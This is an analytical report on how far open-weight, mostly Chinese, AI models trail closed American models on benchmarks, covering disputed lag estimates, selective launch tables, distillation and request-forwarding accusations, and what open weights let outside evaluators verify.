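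"Clearly better" is a generous standard for the open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times using random samples of its benchmark scores, leaving some out and counting others twice. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

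Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It came out on April 20 with an index score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on November 18, so under the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Under the generous rule, the scores are uncertain enough that K2.6 might count as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's December models. Its lag could then be as short as two and a half months, counting from just before Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record in February.

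The generous rule makes it easier for a model to count as having caught up if it has been tested on fewer benchmarks, because its score is less certain. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points also looks like more than four months of progress, since it is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Another analysis, from spring 2026, used 17 benchmarks and separated the public ones from the private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. By spring 2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

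This is the broadest evidence that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are, and it fits Epoch AI's own warning that developers of these models seem to work harder at improving public scores. The evidence is not clean, though, because the private benchmarks lean towards hard mathematics, trick questions and abstract puzzles, and only two of them involve much code. Open-weight models might be weaker at those subjects even if the questions were public.

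Two technical problems could also make the lag on private tests look larger than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their tasks from Chinese labs often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, some of which may serve a slightly broken version. OpenAI has also had access to supposedly private problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have made closed models look better there than they were.

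*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a simpler rule and a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time. Raschka counts the days from the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the public release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on September 1. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 130 days.

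By December 3, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, although neither K3.1 Pro nor Fable 5.1 had changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until another open-weight model scores higher.

| Estimate | Models | Tests | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
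| CAISI (months calculated) | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open-weight models | 9 public | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open-weight models | 8 private | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | November 4 | 64 days |
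| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 3 | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests affects the estimate most. The first two rows of the table cover the same model in the same month, but their estimates differ by a factor of four. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about as capable as GPT-5. The two-month estimate also relies on DeepSeek's reported scores, so some of the difference may come from DeepSeek's harness and settings.

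The lag also varies by skill. In June, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, but CAISI put its cybersecurity skills level with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's next model could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April.

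The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security". Its main example is that comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which shows a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six, and covers one skill. The committees' stronger argument is that anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

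Some estimates cover open-weight models and others cover Chinese ones, though people often quote them as if they were the same. The distinction has made little difference in 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Excluding every open-weight model from outside China barely changed the results of the analysis of 17 benchmarks for the period after July 2024. China's closed models made no difference either in Epoch AI's data from the spring, where Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

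The distinction could matter more if Chinese labs stop publishing their best models. It already matters for America. Raschka found that on December 3 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines will be about three months further behind if it insists on an American one.

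The measured gap depends partly on which release date is used. Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro as a paid service on October 23. Franzen (2026) reported at the time, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that the company planned to release the weights on November 4. Measured from the launch, the model was 52 days behind Fable 5.1. The launch date seems better for comparing what the labs can do, and the weights release date for someone who needs to download the model.

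Counting unreleased models would probably lengthen most of these lags, because American labs finish models well before they sell them and sometimes never offer them to the public. But an unreleased model changes the lag only if it reached the Chinese model's level before any public model did. Kimi K3's 95-day lag runs from about April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to July 27, when Moonshot AI planned to publish K3's weights. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so counting it would add 16 days if it was already at K3's level.

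Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement, so the true gap would be even larger, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, so counting only the American ones would exaggerate the American lead.

### The lag in coding alone

Nobody has published a good estimate of the gap for coding alone. Applying Raschka's rule to individual coding benchmarks gives rough estimates, which vary as much as those for general ability.

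On SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.1 led the public models for nine days in April, so it had no lag then. GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%, and CAISI dates its open-weight release to June 16. The first publicly available American model to score higher was Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, which makes the lag 61 days. The labs reported all of these scores themselves, on a benchmark with many faulty tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Artificial Analysis ran the models, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best American models in November, so it had no measurable lag.

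PortBench gives a longer lag. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, far below the 60% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on February 5, so GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind at its own release. Estimating the full lag would require PortBench scores for older American models, but CAISI's tables don't include GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, the two models whose overall ability DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched.

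ExpertCrowd-SWE has the same limitation. Toptal tested seven recent models in October, and the two Chinese ones scored about half as high as the leader. Running last year's Claude and GPT models on the same 100 tasks would show whether that gap amounts to four months or twelve.

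## How does competition between Chinese and Western labs affect what is reported?

Competition mostly affects which scores labs choose to publish. Chinese and American labs both pick the tests, rivals and settings for their launch tables, and a good table helps them raise money and win customers. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot AI had secretly used Claude to answer some Kimi users' requests. Moonshot AI denies the accusation, which could matter more for scores than any other. Kimi's weights are public, so outsiders can test the model without using Moonshot AI's service.

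### Who gains from a high score?

Moonshot AI's revenue rose steeply around the launch of Kimi K3 in July. 林 (2026), in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (roughly, "Moonshot AI answers doubts about distillation and paused subscriptions"), put its annualised revenue above $300 million in mid-June. By August it was over $1 billion, according to 中国企业家杂志's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) (roughly, "Three apologies from Kimi in half a year"). The magazine also cites reports that Moonshot has raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong.

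Z.ai's shares already trade there. Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, reported that they jumped after the company released GLM-5.2's weights in June. Z.ai's investors had good news besides the benchmark results, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 a few days earlier.

Anthropic has at least as much at stake. It filed on October 26 to list on Nasdaq, at a planned valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion. Investors will want to know whether K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, can do the same work.

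A low-priced model can attract customers with a near-tie on a benchmark, while a lab that charges more needs a visible lead. DeepSeek charges about 1 yuan per million input tokens for V4.1 Flash at off-peak times, compared with 13 yuan for K3.1 Pro. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Flash's weekly use grew ninefold within a week of its October release.

Some American companies also profit when Chinese models look good. Amazon began selling access to K3 in September under a revenue-sharing deal, and in October business customers of OpenAI's Codex gained the option to pay for K3 through Baseten, a hosting company. In July, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies signed a letter opposing limits on Chinese open models.

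Benchmark gaps also come up in arguments over US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo open models at the research institute Ai2, expects composite scores to keep informing policy even though they hide a lot. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) points out that an average can hide one test on which a model did dramatically worse.

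The size of the gap can't settle the argument over export controls. Supporters can cite the eight-month lag CAISI estimated as proof that the controls work, and a two-month lag as proof that Chinese labs are copying American models or smuggling chips. Opponents can call the controls unnecessary if the lag is long and useless if it is short. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how the Chinese labs reached their scores.

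### Two launch tables from autumn 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, six weeks after Cognition published results for SWE-2. SWE-2 is built on Kimi K3, but Cognition chose the comparisons itself. Both companies used a benchmark of their own:

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | SWE-2 (Cognition) |
|---|---|---|
| In-house benchmark | Kimi Code Bench 3.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
| Model's score | 61.2% | 50.0% |
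| Scores to compare it with | Kimi K3 55.95% (in the launch text) | GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 50.9%, Kimi K3 44.2% |
| A weak result | 38.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra | Behind two rivals on its own benchmark |

Cognition's comparison is more useful because it shows both what the extra training added to K3 and which rivals were still ahead. On Kimi Code Bench, the text of Moonshot AI's launch post compares K3.1 Pro only with its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro came within a point of Opus 5.5, the text names two American rivals.

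Moonshot AI did publish unfavorable results. Franzen lists six of its comparisons, including the 30-point loss to GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science and a win on SWE-Marathon, where K3.1 Pro scored 51.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 46.3%. Franzen also notes that Moonshot AI combined its own test results with scores from elsewhere, so the models ran in different agent software and under different conditions.

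In July, Moonshot AI had been more open about its in-house test. Moonshot AI's model card for K3 gave five rivals' scores on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, including Claude Fable 5's win, and counted the tasks that rivals refused. Those counts matter because the benchmark includes cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks and scored 64.8%, while K3 scored 72.9%. If every refusal counted as a failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the tasks it attempted was:

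```
64.8% × 80 / 70 = 74.1%
```

That is slightly above K3's score on all 80. K3 could have scored higher or lower on just those 70 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better programmer. But a company that writes its own benchmark can lower a rival's score by including tasks that the rival's safety rules forbid, even if it grades every answer fairly.

The footnotes also weaken the case for K3's first place on SWE-Marathon. Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of its tasks, which Moonshot AI says may have lowered its score. Moonshot AI had also adjusted the tasks for Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. This may help explain why it reported a much higher score for Opus 4.8 than Abundant AI did.

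At least one difference in settings probably put K3 at a disadvantage. On PostTrainBench, in which a model trains another model, Moonshot AI ran K3 on H20 chips but used official results from faster H100 chips for three of its rivals.

**The launch post gives K3.1 Pro's scores but not what a finished task costs.** Moonshot AI cut the price per token by a third. However, 中国企业家杂志 describes tests by developers in which K3.1 Pro used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3. If the mix of input and output stayed the same, the cost of a task changed as follows:

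```
low end:   0.67 × 1.6 = 1.07   (7% more)
high end:  0.67 × 2.4 = 1.61   (61% more)
```

Some of that increase may have been temporary. On October 26, Moonshot AI apologised for using up subscribers' allowances unnecessarily, restored part of them, and said it was reducing needless calls to helper agents.

### The paid-promotion allegation

On October 24, the day after K3.1 Pro's launch, an X user named Elshayib alleged that Moonshot AI was paying foreign influencers to promote Kimi and telling them not to label the posts as paid. Moonshot AI had not responded by October 30, according to 中国企业家杂志.

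The alleged undisclosed payments to influencers would make their reviews of a model unreliable. This matters because someone who distrusts a lab's own results table may turn instead to programmers who have used the model for a week. The payments wouldn't affect benchmark results such as Terminal-Bench scores, because influencers don't run those tests.

### Accusations of distillation, and the replies

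*Distillation* means training one model on another model's outputs. For example, DeepSeek used answers from its large R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and R1's licence lets others distil it too. Anthropic also distils its own models. The dispute is over labs that distil a competitor's model without permission.

| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
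| February 23 | Anthropic | MiniMax, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Over 13 million, 3.4 million and 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| July 22 | Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official | Moonshot AI | Large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| September 10 | Anthropic | Seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot AI in May–July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days |

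In February, The Decoder reported that programming was among the skills MiniMax and Moonshot AI tried to acquire, and that OpenAI and Google had described similar attempts by Chinese labs. None of the three accused labs had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the claims. Fortune (2026) compared the claims with Anthropic's own record. In 2025, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

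In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios, the official, had made the accusation. A day earlier, Moonshot AI had denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited the improvement to the model's new architecture. China responded that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* said the US claim lacked evidence.

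Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, also said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His concession is somewhat credible because he made it while criticizing K3, arguing that open-weight models reduce the profits of leading labs.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) went further than the earlier claims, alleging that Moonshot AI had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to users as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. It also accused DeepSeek of forwarding requests. 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026; roughly, "Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it") reports that Moonshot AI declined to comment to Bloomberg. 中国企业家杂志 reports that the company publicly denied the forwarding claim the day after Anthropic's report and said it would take legal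 action.

Anthropic's report includes dates and numbers of accounts, which makes it specific enough to take seriously. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. The report also gives only limited support to Kratsios's claim. Anthropic says that one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but its case study of Moonshot AI names only Opus.

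### What would distillation mean for a benchmark score?

A distilled model still has to solve each task itself, so its score measures what it can do, regardless of whose work it learned from. For example, a model that learned from Claude how to track down a Django bug and then fixes a new one has legitimately solved that task.

Distillation could inflate a score if the training material included the benchmark's own tasks. Suppose a lab removes SWE-bench from its data but trains on millions of Claude's coding sessions. If one of those sessions contains the Django username fix, the new model can still memorise it. Anthropic says Alibaba targeted software engineering, among other skills, but doesn't claim Alibaba collected answers to benchmark tasks.

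Distillation would also change what the lag between the two countries' labs means. A lab can't learn from a rival's model until it has access to that model, so a four-month lag would partly measure how quickly the lab can copy. The lag might grow if the copying stopped.

How much it would grow is disputed. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected. Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese labs but is "not a panacea". In February he argued that it matters less as labs rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Neither states the effect in benchmark points. A researcher could measure it by training two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and testing both on private tasks.

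The number of exchanges a lab collects is a poor guide to how much it benefits from them. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba collected more than six times as many as Moonshot AI over the same months, but it was Moonshot AI's K3, released that July, that reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index.

Forwarding requests to Claude would be a much bigger problem for benchmarks than distillation, because an evaluator who tested Kimi through Moonshot AI's service might be grading Claude. Anthropic doesn't allege that this happened with any benchmark, and K3.1 Pro's results make it unlikely. K3.1 Pro scored 25 points lower than Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench Science and 29 points lower on sudo L7, Surge AI's test of engineering judgement. If Opus had been answering most of the questions, the scores should have been closer.

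### Are closed models better than their scores suggest?

Lambert thinks Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because high scores help them attract funding and users. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he says that an open model is usually less robust, and less useful overall, than a closed model with a similar score. That difference should matter most to someone who keeps giving a model new kinds of problems. Lambert builds open models for a living, so this view is not self-serving.

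K3.1 Pro's uneven progress supports this. Franzen reports that in Artificial Analysis' tests, the model scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for K3. Its SciCode score was 61%, only two points higher than K3's.

Moonshot AI's own benchmark points the same way. The contrast is clearest in the odds of success (the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed):

```
Terminal-Bench 4.0:     (67 / 33) / (13 / 87)            = 13.6 times K3's odds
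Kimi Code Bench 3.0:    (61.2 / 38.8) / (55.95 / 44.05)  =  1.2 times K3's odds
```

The Terminal-Bench result alone suggests a model much better at programming than K3. Moonshot AI's internal test suggests only a modest improvement, although its tasks may be of a kind K3 already handled well.

But closed models can be just as uneven. On sudo L7, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page shows Meta's closed model Muse Wonder 1.0 level with Gemini 4 Argon, just below K3.1 Pro. The Claude and GPT models did much better. Lambert's claim may therefore be true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not of closed models in general. CAISI's private coding test also supported the claim only weakly.

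Cognition built SWE-2 and its successor, SWE-2.1, on Kimi K3, which is evidence against the view that K3 is good only at benchmarks. Cognition sells a coding agent to professional programmers, a market close to the one Lambert expects closed models to dominate. Building its products on a model that did well only on benchmarks would have been a costly mistake.

Cognition's choice suggests only that K3 was among the best open-weight models for the purpose, because a company needs a model's weights to retrain it thoroughly, which rules out Claude and GPT-6. SWE-2's score fell steeply on the new version of FrontierCode, which fits Lambert's view better, but Muse Wonder's fell by almost as much, so the drop doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones either.

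Programmers' opinions are mixed evidence too. Shen quotes Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who used GLM-5.2 "all day" and called it the first open model good enough for daily work. His praise also implies that earlier open models with impressive scores were not good enough.

### What open weights let outsiders check

An evaluator who runs downloaded weights knows which model is answering and that the developer can't change anything between tests. With a closed model, the evaluator has to trust the company on both points. Evaluators of K3.1 Pro had to do the same for the 12 days before Moonshot AI released its weights.

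A researcher who has a model's weights can look for signs that it has memorised an answer by calculating the probability it assigns to each token of a gold patch. An unusually high probability for an arbitrary name, compared with other names that would work equally well, suggests that the model was trained on the fix. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal these probabilities.

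An evaluator can test a model on tasks its developer has never seen by keeping both the tasks and the answers on its own machines. Private tasks don't always expose a weakness. In Hugging Face's *Update MDPBench evaluation results*, a team that tests how well models read documents in 17 languages gave K3 83.6 overall and 85.6 on the test's private portion. That isn't a coding test, but the same kind of comparison would be useful for code.

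Cognition could test K3 on the same tasks before and after training it further, to measure what that training changed. Outsiders could compare K3 and K3.1 Pro in the same way to find out which skills Moonshot AI's extra training improved.

Open weights don't reveal the training data, so they can't prove or rule out distillation. K3's weights are also hard to use because they are so large. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about 4 bits each, take up around 1.4 terabytes of memory on their own. Few university researchers have a machine with that much memory, and those who rent K3 from a hosting company have to trust that company to run it correctly.
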